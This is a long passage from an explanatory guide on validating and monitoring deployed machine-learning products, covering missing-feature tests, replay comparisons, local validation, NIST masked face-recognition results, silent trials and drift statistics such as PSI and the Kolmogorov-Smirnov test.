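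A user could instead delete the missing column from the past cases too, so that TabPFN uses only the features that the past and new cases share. This amounts to almost instant retraining. It would probably help, because TabFSBench found that models trained on the reduced set of features did better than models trained on the full set and then given filled-in values. But whenever a column disappeared, the product would need the past cases, or someone with access to them, and the supplier often cannot share them. The supplier could send stored calculations instead, but these would have been prepared for a fixed list of columns.

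| Version | Recommended maximum rows | Recommended maximum features |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

Newer versions of TabPFN handle much larger tables, but TabPFN-3.5 still replaces a missing value with the average of its column. It also receives a flag marking the value as missing, so it can in principle give a filled-in average less weight than a real measurement. Prior Labs tested the model on new groups, later periods, text and images, but reports no test with whole columns removed.

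Other developers don't fill in missing values at all. *Data Language Models* (2026) presents Schema-1, a model that treats the pattern of gaps as information. Averaged over 15 datasets, it ranked cases better with 70% of the values missing than any competing system did with 50% missing. However, the missing values were scattered at random through the test data, so each row lost a different set. This resembles the random removals in TabFSBench more than a broken analyser, which removes the same related features from every patient's record.

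The best evidence from data with features that were actually missing comes from *SHIFT* (2026), which uses genetic data to predict how long cancer patients will survive. The records of one group of US patients had never included 175 of the 197 features. During training, the developers hid varying shares of the features so that the model learned to predict from the rest. This model clearly beat models that had trained on all 197 features and then filled the gaps with averages or values from similar patients. A supplier of a packaged product could use the same technique, since it can hide features in its own training data without seeing the user's.

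The loss also depends on the data. TabFSBench includes a further test on a table of 118 features that describe how similar two business listings are, for example in name and address. With 40% of the features missing at random, LightGBM's accuracy fell only from 0.970 to 0.967, whereas its average loss on the main two-outcome tasks was 19%. Almost any model can manage without a feature if others carry similar information, but no model can recover information that only the missing feature carried.

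Flexible models can also introduce a new weakness, which is sensitivity to column order. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that reordering the columns could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Small changes to the models removed this effect without reducing accuracy. *TabFM* (2026), a more recent model, also encodes the position of each column. Unless the supplier has ruled out such an effect, the product's input specification should fix the order of the columns as well as their names and units.

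## Tests to run before release or purchase

Benchmarks such as TabFSBench can't replace tests of the product itself. The supplier can run almost any test because it has the model and the training data. A buyer often sees only the scores, but can still do a lot of testing. The table lists six kinds of test, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Test | Can a buyer who sees only scores run it? |
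|---|---|
| Automatic checks of the inputs | Yes, with a copy of the input specification |
| Replaying records through old and new software | Yes, if the supplier provides a test copy of both versions |
| A fixed reference set | Yes, if the product accepts stored cases |
| Accuracy by site, device and year | Yes, for its own sites, but only the supplier knows which groups it left out of training |
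| Removing groups of features | Yes, if staff can edit the data sent to a test copy |
| Altering inputs artificially | Yes, on the same condition |

### Checking inputs against the specification

A short program can check recent records against the input specification for wrong units, values outside the permitted range, impossible dates and blank fields. This check requires neither the model nor outcome data. The program should also compare sites, because a field that is blank in 2% of records at one hospital and 40% at another suggests a fault, even if the specification allows blanks.

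These checks miss wrong values that look ordinary, such as those behind the Equifax credit-score error, and changes that the labels don't record. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) gives an example from CT scans. Software builds the image from a scan using a filter called a kernel, which can be soft or sharp. Soliman ran a lung-nodule detector on pairs of images built from the same scan with different kernels. The measured diameter of 155 nodules changed by 0.27 mm on average, which moved eight of them (5.2%) across one of the size limits that doctors use to decide on follow-up. The detector's confidence hardly changed, so it did not reveal the problem.

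An automatic check on images should measure the pixels as well as read the label in the file, because the label may not show that the reconstruction method has changed. In scans of a test object, Soliman found the same kernel label, "STANDARD", on images produced by two different reconstruction methods. Four simple measurements of noise and sharpness, taken from the images, distinguished the two methods with an AUROC of up to 0.99.

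Checking the product's output is also worthwhile, because an accuracy figure would not reveal faults in how the product labels and displays its results. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, on a product used in Moscow, reports that the first functional tests found faults of this kind.

### Replaying records through old and new software

In a replay, the tester runs the same records through the current and new versions of the software, then compares the scores case by case. This isolates the effect of the software change. The average score is a poor summary because gains and losses cancel out. A better measure is the number of negative flips, which are cases that the current version gets right and the new one gets wrong.

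*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) lists negative flips and McNemar's test, from 1947, among the established methods for matched results. McNemar's test ignores every case on which the two versions agree. If b cases changed for the better and c for the worse, the test calculates:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If neither version is really better, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In the Norwegian comparison of two versions of Transpara, the mammography product, 58 cancers found at screening gained the top score and 11 lost it. The formula gives (58 − 11)² / (58 + 11), or 32, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among cancers found between screening rounds, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it. The result is 0.02, which is no evidence of a change.

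The 11 losses can still be harmful even if the new version does well on this test. Larsen and colleagues report that both radiologists had independently rated three of those 11 cancers as at least moderately suspicious. A person should review every negative flip before the new version goes live.

A replay can't reveal errors that both versions share, or faults that arise before the records reach the software. It can also miss errors that grow with time, such as those caused by a program that keeps using its release date as today's date. Testers can check for these by moving the system clock and every date in the records forward by 28 days, which keeps the weekdays the same. In most products the scores should not change. If they do, some part of the software is probably using another date.

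### A fixed reference set for updates

A reference set consists of stored cases with known outcomes that the tester runs through every new version. Unlike the records in an ordinary replay, these cases stay the same for years, so the tester can compare version 5 with version 1 and notice a decline in performance that was too small to see in any single update. The set should include rare and difficult cases, since a random sample may contain hardly any.

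Tests of this kind have been run before. The UK's breast-screening service tests its human readers every year on sets of difficult cases with confirmed diagnoses, and researchers have run successive versions of an AI product on the same sets. The Moscow product went through its fifth round of calibration tests before the city's health insurance system began to pay for its use in January 2023.

The set has to be large enough to include the kind of case that an update might damage. In the Norwegian data, the 11 losses were 1.5% of the 737 cancers found at screening. If an update affects a share q of true cases, the chance that a set of n true cases includes at least one affected case is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1.5%, that chance is 53% for a set of 50 cancers and 95% for a set of 200.

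A reference set's inputs never change, so testing on it doesn't measure how a product performs on new equipment. A hospital that buys a new scanner should add cases from that scanner and keep the old ones. It should also withhold the outcomes from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to those cases.

### Accuracy at sites the model has never seen

Suppliers usually measure accuracy on a random part of their data that they kept out of training. Those cases come from the same hospitals, machines and months as the training cases, so a high score is weak evidence of performance elsewhere. A stricter test keeps a whole group of cases out of training, such as those from one hospital, one type of camera or the most recent year, and measures accuracy on that group.

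*Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review of AI for radiology in which 81% of the published tests on outside data found lower accuracy. In about a quarter of the tests, AUROC fell by 0.10 or more. The review covers research models as well as commercial products, so the figures for commercial products alone may differ.

When a model ranks cases poorly on new data, its threshold can fail too. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) tested two versions of a model that looks for signs of acute stroke on CT images. On outside scans from 52 patients, their AUROCs were 0.47 and 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. With thresholds chosen on the earlier data, one version had a sensitivity above 97% but a specificity below 6%, because it flagged nearly everything.

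Local validation is the buyer's own form of this test. It needs only the scores and the outcomes:

1. Define the outcome in advance, because a different definition of sepsis, for example, can change AUROC considerably.
2. Take every eligible case from a recent period, without leaving out awkward ones.
3. Give the product only the data that staff had at the time of each prediction.
4. Apply the threshold that the hospital plans to use, and compare the alerts with the outcomes.

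The number of true cases determines how precise the answer is. For a sensitivity p measured on n true cases, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. If the product catches 80 of 100 true cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 72% to 88%. If it catches 320 of 400, the interval runs from 76% to 84%.

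The hospital should report the worst group as well as the average, since a good result at a large site can hide a bad one at a small site. But small groups also produce bad results by chance. Suppose ten wards have 20 true cases each, and the product's real sensitivity is 80% in all of them. The lowest of the ten results will typically be about 13 of 20, or 65%. The hospital should therefore choose the groups and their minimum size beforehand and give a confidence interval for each.

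A silent trial is the way to test whether the live data feed delivers the same values as the old records, because local validation on those records can't show this.

### Removing features that fail together

The TabFSBench results showed that losing a few important features can make a model less accurate than a fixed guess. To find out whether this could happen to a product, the tester first lists the systems that supply its inputs, such as the laboratory, the bedside monitors and the pharmacy. The tester then blanks out all the inputs from one system at a time, each time recording the accuracy, the number of alerts and whether the product warns anyone that data are missing.

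In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 15 versions of a model that predicts sudden kidney damage up to 48 hours ahead. They used three network designs, with five random starting points for each, and the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. On ordinary test data, the versions were almost equally accurate.

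The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed all blood tests outside a basic panel of seven. Accuracy fell and varied more between the copies, although a model that relied on the state of the patient's kidneys should have been largely unaffected. Two copies that differed only in their random starting point changed their decisions mostly for different patients.

A removal test covers only the outages that somebody has thought of. Like TabFSBench, it doesn't capture gaps that are themselves informative.

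### Why equal scores can hide different models

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause of this divergence underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but work in different ways. Nothing in the training data favours one of these models over another, so the one the supplier gets depends on an arbitrary detail, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

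The glucose model from the first section can illustrate this. Suppose it receives two readings for each patient, one from the laboratory and one from a bedside meter:

log-odds = −6 + a × laboratory reading + b × meter reading

If the two readings always agree in the training data, every model in which a + b = 0.03 gives the same scores. One model might use only the laboratory reading (a = 0.03, b = 0), and another only the meter reading (a = 0, b = 0.03). No test on similar data can distinguish them. But if the meters at a new hospital read 20% too low, the laboratory model gives a patient with a true glucose of 180 mg/dL a risk of 35%, while the meter model gives 16%. With a threshold of 20%, only the laboratory model raises an alert.

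The 2020 paper's clearest numbers come from tests on photographs of everyday objects. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random starting point. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested every copy on both ordinary and artificially damaged photographs. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

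| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the spread between them was 24 times as large on pixelated ones. A copy one standard deviation above the average got 22% of the pixelated photographs right, and a copy one standard deviation below got 17%. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely helped predict how well it would do on pixelated ones. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on damaged images, but its copies also differed more on those images than on ordinary photographs.

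The AUROCs of ten copies of a model for diabetic retinopathy in eye photographs also varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed in calibration on the fifth.

These models are old, but a stress test result still applies only to the trained copy that was tested. If the supplier retrains the product, even on the same data with the same settings, it needs to be tested again.

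### Digital face masks: a test by the US standards institute

In early 2020, people around the world began to wear masks, which suddenly changed the input to face recognition products. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already tested commercial face recognition regularly. It had millions of suitable photographs, but almost none showed masks, so it drew them on with software.

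*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) reports the first round, which tested 89 algorithms that suppliers had submitted before the pandemic. Each algorithm compared two photographs to determine whether they showed the same person. One was an unmasked photograph from an application for immigration benefits, and the other was taken at a US border crossing and had a mask drawn on it. The test used 6.2 million images of a million people. The researchers varied the mask's shape, its colour and how much of the nose it covered.

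NIST tested each algorithm as a black box, without retraining or adjusting it, so a buyer with a test copy could use the same method. An algorithm can fail to recognise the right person (a false non-match) or accept the wrong one (a false match). NIST set each threshold so that no more than one impostor in 100,000 would be accepted, then counted the false non-matches.

Without masks, the best algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3% of people. With the mask that covered most of the face, the lowest failure rate was about 5%. Some algorithms that had failed on fewer than 1% of unmasked faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. A presentation by NIST (2020) compares two algorithms on the same light-blue mask. One algorithm's failure rate rose from 0.4% to 2.4%, and the other's rose from 1% to 43%. A buyer who saw only the unmasked results would have had little reason to expect such a difference.

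The shape and colour of the mask also mattered. Wide masks caused about twice as many failures as rounder ones, and most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones. The researchers could not explain the effect of colour. Testing with only one type of mask would not have revealed either difference.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, November 2020) reports the second round, which included 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. NIST did not know which of them the suppliers had adapted to handle masks.

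| | Before the pandemic | Since mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 89 | 65 |
| Failures on masked faces among some algorithms that did well without masks | 20% to 50% | 10% to 40% |
| Typical rise in failures, mask below the nose | 10-fold | 6-fold |
| Typical rise, mask over the nose | 25-fold | 20-fold |
| Typical rise, mask up to the eyes | 36-fold | 30-fold |

The median failure rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than in the first round. Some suppliers had cut their failures to a tenth of their earlier level, but the lowest failure rate for the largest mask was still about 5%. The best results with masks only matched those of the leading algorithms on unmasked faces in mid-2017.

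The second round also tested pairs in which both photographs showed a mask, as might happen if an airport photographed masked passengers at check-in and again at the gate. Many algorithms had fewer false non-matches on these pairs, but at the same threshold most had 10 to 100 times as many false matches. A system set to accept at most one impostor in 100,000 could therefore accept one in 1,000. Only two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rate roughly constant. A buyer who measured only false non-matches would have chosen this arrangement and weakened security without knowing it.

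Digital masks fit each face well, have one plain colour and can't affect the camera, whereas a real black mask may cause a camera to overexpose the skin around the eyes. The US Department of Homeland Security tested real masks that autumn, with 582 volunteers and 60 combinations of camera and algorithm. Inavate reports that the median system identified 93% of people without masks and 77% of people with them. The best system identified 96% of people with masks, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers*.

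Both tests found a substantial loss in the typical system and a much smaller one in the best. The two tests' losses are not comparable, because the Homeland Security figures include failures to take a usable photograph. AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reports that in the test with real masks, differences in accuracy between racial groups grew when people wore them, even in the better systems. NIST had put off studying this problem.

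Suppliers have since replaced the algorithms behind the 2020 error rates, so a buyer today should ask for the results of the exact version on offer. NIST kept the mask test open, and it had received 263 algorithms by the time Neurotechnology, one of the suppliers, published its page *FRTE Face Masks Effects*. NIST's main test of one-to-one face recognition is still running. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a new edition from March 2026. Ngan and colleagues also advise owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images, with real masks.

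### Whether artificial changes predict real ones

The main objection to testing with altered inputs is that a product may cope with the artificial change and fail on the real one, or the reverse. The best recent evidence in favour of such tests comes from models that label each part of a street photograph as road, car, person and so on. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared each model's accuracy on artificially altered images with its accuracy on real images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

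| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reasonable substitute for real ones overall. But the average may overstate how well the method works, because a better model will tend to do better on both sets of images whatever the cause. The weak results for fog and night are more worrying for a buyer who needs to know about one specific change.

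Simple alterations have worked less well as tests on medical images. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on another. They tried to predict the change in accuracy by adjusting the brightness, contrast or sharpness of the original images. Predictions from the best adjustment had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change.

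Training a second model to redraw each X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it raised the correlation to 0.93. On mammograms the correlation was 0.69, and the redrawn images understated the size of the loss.

The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks because it pools two scanners. Accuracy fell on one and rose on the other, and the redrawn images predicted the direction correctly every time. But Kendall's τ, which measures how well the method ranks the models, was only 0.49. There were nine models for each scanner. If all nine lost accuracy on one scanner and all nine gained on the other, a method that predicted only the direction and ordered the models at random within each group would have a τ of about 0.53. A buyer could therefore use the redrawn images to identify a scanner that was likely to cause trouble, but they would probably be little help in choosing between products for that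 scanner. The method also needs images from the new scanner, which a supplier may not have.

An artificial change can be too strong in one respect and too weak in another. Soliman's simulated kernel changed the measured size of nodules by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real kernel did, but altered the fine texture of the image far less. Strengthening or weakening the simulation would correct one error and make the other worse.

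A model's score can even rise when its inputs get worse. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification*, the two versions of the stroke model performed no better than guessing on the original outside scans. When the researchers added noise to imitate a lower X-ray dose, the AUROC of one version rose to between 0.64 and 0.75. They take this as a sign that the model is very sensitive to the form of its inputs, and warn against the false conclusion that a lower dose makes a stroke easier to see.

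Tests should also cover several levels of severity for a change. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied seven levels of contrast to the same images and found that the ranking of the models depended on the level, so a tester should be wary of a single overall score.

These problems mostly concern images. In tables, many real faults are simple arithmetic changes or gaps. Dividing every glucose reading by 18, for example, produces the same numbers that the laboratory would send if it changed units. A test can also reproduce a blank column or a wrong date exactly. Artificial tests can therefore closely predict the effect of such faults. For a new scanner, they are better used to look for weaknesses, because only real images from that scanner can show how accurate the product will be.

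### An acceptance plan for an invented hospital

In this hypothetical example, a hospital wants to buy a product that warns nurses when a patient may need intensive care within 24 hours. The hospital has a main site and a smaller one. Last year it admitted 20,000 patients, 1,000 of whom needed intensive care.

The hospital writes down its pass marks before anyone sees a score. Its emergency team can visit at most eight extra patients a day, which limits the number of alerts. The paper checklist that nurses now use caught 60% of the patients who needed intensive care, so a product that catches a smaller share at either site would be a step back. To justify its price, the product should catch at least 65% overall.

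| Test | Pass mark | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Send 20 records with planted errors in units, ranges, dates and blanks | Product rejects or flags all 20 | 19: fail |
| Move the clock and all dates in 5,000 records forward by 28 days | No score changes | No change: pass |
| Run a reference set of 400 cases twice, a week apart | Identical scores | Identical: pass |
| Measure accuracy on last year's 20,000 admissions | Sensitivity of 65% overall and 60% at each site; no more than 8 alerts a day | 68% overall, 72% and 56% by site; 7.1 alerts a day: fail |
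| Remove all data from the laboratory, the monitors and the pharmacy in turn | Product shows a warning or still catches 55% | Without laboratory data, 31% and no warning: fail |
| Raise and lower each blood test by 10% | Number of alerts changes by no more than 15% | Largest change 9%: pass |

The planted error that got through was a date with the day and month swapped. The supplier changes the interface to accept only one date format.

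At the smaller site, the product caught 140 of 250 patients, or 56%. The supplier pointed out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 50% to 62%, so the true figure could be above 60%. That was correct, but the hospital had made a written rule in advance to use the measured figure. Without that rule, the hospital might have accepted the supplier's argument.

The removal test helped to find the cause. Removing lactate, one of the blood tests, changed many scores at the main site but none at the smaller one. The smaller site's laboratory uses a different code for lactate, so the product had been filling in an average instead of using the results. The automatic checks found nothing because the hospital's own records had no gaps. After staff matched the code, the product caught 165 of the 250 patients (66%) and raised 7.2 alerts a day across both sites.

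The hospital can reuse the same records for this second measurement because matching a code does not involve the outcomes. If it had lowered the threshold until the product caught enough patients, it would have needed other records to check the result. The supplier also adds a warning for missing laboratory data, and the hospital repeats all the tests on the corrected version.

Under the contract, the hospital will run the reference set again after an update and refuse the update if more than four of the set's 200 true cases lose their alert. A doctor will review any case that loses its alert. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends similar arrangements for software that reads tissue samples, with warning and stop thresholds set in advance, a new assessment after any change of scanner or software, and a plan for returning to the previous version. Soliman reports that two US radiology bodies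 adopted guidance in May 2026 that also recommends local acceptance tests and predefined rules for stopping.

The hospital still doesn't show the alerts to nurses. All six tests used stored or edited records, and the live feed may deliver blood results later than the archive shows, or in a different form.

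## Silent trials and drift monitoring

In a silent trial, a product runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. The hospital in the last example needs one to test its live feed before nurses see any alerts. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" among the other names for a silent trial.

The trial is also the last chance to measure accuracy before the product influences the outcomes it predicts. After release, an alert may lead to treatment that keeps a patient out of intensive care. That alert then counts as a false alarm, so a product that helps patients can look inaccurate.

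### A file format in Toronto

A silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto revealed that a model failed completely on images from current patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On stored images, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on images from current clinic visits without showing the results to the doctors. Its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance, and it flagged all 523 kidneys.

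The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks compared with 61. The proportion of left to right kidneys had changed. The training images were JPEG files, which discard some fine detail to save space, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep it.

| Change | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Model also receives age and side of kidney | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
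| New images saved as JPEG before the model reads them | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Model retrained with the trial's images and tested on later ones | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The first and third rows use the same patients and the same training images, so image preparation accounts for nearly all of the failure. The difference in age was statistically significant, but correcting for it hardly helped. Monitoring only patients' ages would have triggered an alarm and led the team to investigate the wrong cause.

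Saving the images as JPEG restored most of the model's ability to rank obstructed kidneys above unobstructed ones, but it did not fix the threshold. The team had set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, and the model still flagged 74% of unobstructed ones. The evidence is also weaker than the count of 523 kidneys suggests, because they came from 150 patients, many of whom had several scans.

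### What to record and what to decide

The Toronto team could find the cause because it had kept the images. A hospital that stores only the scores can discover that a product has failed but will struggle to learn why. A useful record includes:

- the exact inputs that reached the product, and when each arrived
- every case that should have received a score and did not, such as the 29% of women in Aberdeen whose images never reached Mia
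- the score, the threshold, and the versions of the product and of the equipment that supplied the inputs
- what staff did without the product, and when, since an alert at three o'clock is worthless if a doctor called intensive care at noon
- the outcome, defined as in local validation

Staff can use the saved inputs for a quick check that doesn't require patient outcomes. A week or two later, they retrieve the same patients' data from the archive, run the product again and compare each patient's two scores. If the scores differ, the live feed and the archive delivered different data, and the saved inputs show which field caused the difference.

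Outcomes that take a long time to appear are harder to monitor. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. The invented hospital can use transfer to intensive care, which it knows about within a day, even though survival matters more.

Kwong and colleagues also used the trial to find out whether the product suits the clinic. Their model took less than a minute to give a result, and a questionnaire showed that patients didn't know enough about how doctors would use it. A silent trial can't show whether staff will respond sensibly to alerts or whether patients will benefit. The Toronto hospital's procedure addresses both questions in a clinical evaluation after the silent trial.

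At the end of the trial, the hospital can release the product, fix a problem and repeat the trial, or refuse the product. It should write down the conditions for each choice beforehand, as it did for the acceptance tests. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found no formal guidelines for silent trials, and that their methods varied widely. Some trials used measures with no clinical value.

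### How long to run it

The length depends on the smallest change that the hospital needs to notice. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If a change of the chosen size has occurred, the test detects it 80% of the time. To notice that a rate has moved from a known value p₀ to p₁, the number of cases needed is approximately:

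n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose a breast-screening service wants to know whether a product's recall rate has risen from 4% to 6%:

n = [1.96 × 0.196 + 0.84 × 0.237]² / 0.02² ≈ 850 screens

To notice a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it needs:

n = [1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4]² / 0.1² ≈ 85 cancers

At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, a sample of 85 cancers requires about 10,700 screens. A service that screens 25,000 women a year reaches 850 screens in under two weeks and 10,700 in five months. It must then wait up to three more years to learn of the cancers that both the product and the readers missed. Smaller changes take far longer to detect. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% requires about 316 cancers, or 39,500 screens.

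These figures apply only if the old rate of 4% is known exactly. If the service has to estimate that rate too, it needs about 1,860 screens from each period instead of 850.

In the invented hospital, the product caught 705 of the 1,000 patients who needed intensive care last year. The hospital wants to confirm that live sensitivity is above 60%, the level of its paper checklist. If sensitivity is still 70.5%, the trial needs about 165 such patients, which takes two months. At the smaller site, the product caught 66% of them, so the margin above 60% is narrower and the same calculation gives more than 500 patients. That site has only 250 a year, so the trial would last more than two years. It makes more sense for the hospital to check that the smaller site's live inputs match its archive. If they do, last year's result is a fair guide.

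Large faults appear much sooner. Google's team raised its thresholds in London after about two weeks, based on recall rates alone. But any repair changes what the trial is testing, so the hospital should restart its count afterwards. A two-month trial in summer also won't include winter flu patients, so later monitoring has to cover them.

### The population stability index

Once the product is in use, staff can count blank inputs within minutes and alerts within a day. Drift statistics add a comparison of whole distributions. Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI), which divides the scores, or the values of one feature, into bands. With e for the share of cases in a band during the reference period and a for the share now:

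PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

| Score band | Reference share (e) | Current share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × −0.511 = 0.102 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × 0.693 = 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.24 |

By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a major one. Some users set the upper cutoff at 0.20, which would make the change in the example major rather than moderate. Under either convention, the number of alerts has doubled if the threshold lies at the bottom of the high band.

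The cut-offs are rules of thumb with a weak basis. Their rate of false alarms varies with the number of cases, which they ignore. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With ten bands and 100 cases in each period, that average is 0.18, which counts as a moderate change under the cut-offs. With 10,000 cases in each, it is 0.002.

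The cut-offs also don't account for how the change affects the user. Suppose a product flags 1% of cases and a fault reduces that to 0.2%. The product now raises four-fifths fewer alerts, but the PSI calculated on the flagged and unflagged shares is only 0.013. The PSI is also the same when a change is reversed. A high band that shrinks from 40% to 20% gives 0.24 again, so staff must look at the bands to learn whether alerts have doubled or halved.

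### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares a numerical feature in two periods without dividing it into bands. For every value, it calculates the share of cases at or below that value in each period. The largest gap between the two shares is the test statistic, D. If 60% of patients had a glucose reading of 110 mg/dL or less last year and 45% do this month, and no other value gives a larger gap, D is 0.15.

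With n cases in each period, a gap is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That limit is 0.19 for 100 cases, 0.06 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 100,000. A small clinic would miss the glucose gap, while a large network would get alarms about differences too small to matter to doctors.

Testing many features adds false alarms. With 34 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 83%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the 5% by the number of features, but it also makes real changes harder to detect.

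A team at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden measured how well the corrected test works on real data (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*). They tested 34 features in intensive care records from two hospitals in a public sepsis dataset. Their drift score runs from 0 to 1 and appears to be the share of features that fail the test, since the reported scores of 0.412 and 0.029 equal 14/34 and 1/34. They drew 100 batches of patients from each hospital and compared every batch with a reference sample from the first hospital. A score of 0.30 counted as minor drift and 0.90 as major drift.

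| Patients in each batch | Average drift score, second hospital | Second-hospital batches that reached 0.30 | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% | 1.00 |

No batch from the first hospital reached 0.30, so there were no false alarms. But the system needed about 500 patients to detect that the data came from a different hospital. A unit that admits ten patients a day would take about seven weeks to reach that number.

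The delay comes mostly from the threshold. Batches of 100 patients from the second hospital already scored higher than the first hospital's almost every time, so a lower threshold would have caught them. The score also rises with batch size, even though the difference between the hospitals stays the same, because larger samples make more features statistically significant. A fixed threshold of 0.30 is therefore harder to reach with smaller batches. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs a minimum batch size. Setting a separate threshold for each batch size would also solve the problem.

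### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

PSI and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test usually examine one feature at a time, so they miss changes in the relationships between features. Suppose a software fault attaches each patient's blood results to the next patient on the list. Every column contains the same values as before, so neither statistic changes, but the product's scores are now unreliable.

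A classifier can detect this:

1. Label every case from the reference period "old" and every recent case "new".
2. Train a model on half of the cases to predict the label from the features.
3. Measure its AUROC on the other half.

If the two periods are alike, the classifier's AUROC will be close to 0.5, which is no better than chance. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the periods differ, and the features the classifier relies on are the place to look for the difference. In the example, the classifier could learn that high creatinine goes with older age in the old records but not in the new ones.

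The method also works on images, with measurements of noise and sharpness as features. It detects any difference between the periods, relevant or not, so staff have to remove dates, record numbers and anything else that is bound to differ. Otherwise the AUROC will always be 1. The method also needs enough recent cases to train on, so it is slower than counting alerts.

### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

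A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but whether the product has become less accurate depends on how it uses the changed inputs. In TabFSBench, CatBoost did no worse on the credit data without the seven weakest features, even though any drift statistic would have shown an extreme change in those columns.

Harm can also occur without an alarm, because a concept shift can leave the distribution of every feature unchanged. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with a certain blood result, the product will overestimate their risk even though the blood results look the same as last year. Afdideh and colleagues state that the drift score in AEGIS cannot detect this. A count of alerts also will not show that a product has begun to flag different people, as Transpara did after its update.

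Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If staff run a test at the 5% level every week, they have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing at the 0.1% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but detecting a rise in recall from 4% to 6% then takes about 1,780 screens instead of 850.

An alarm is best treated as a reason to investigate. Staff can first check whether a machine, a laboratory code or a piece of software changed on that date, and then whether the change is confined to one site. They can do this before they consider adjusting the product, because recalibrating straight away could hide a broken feed.

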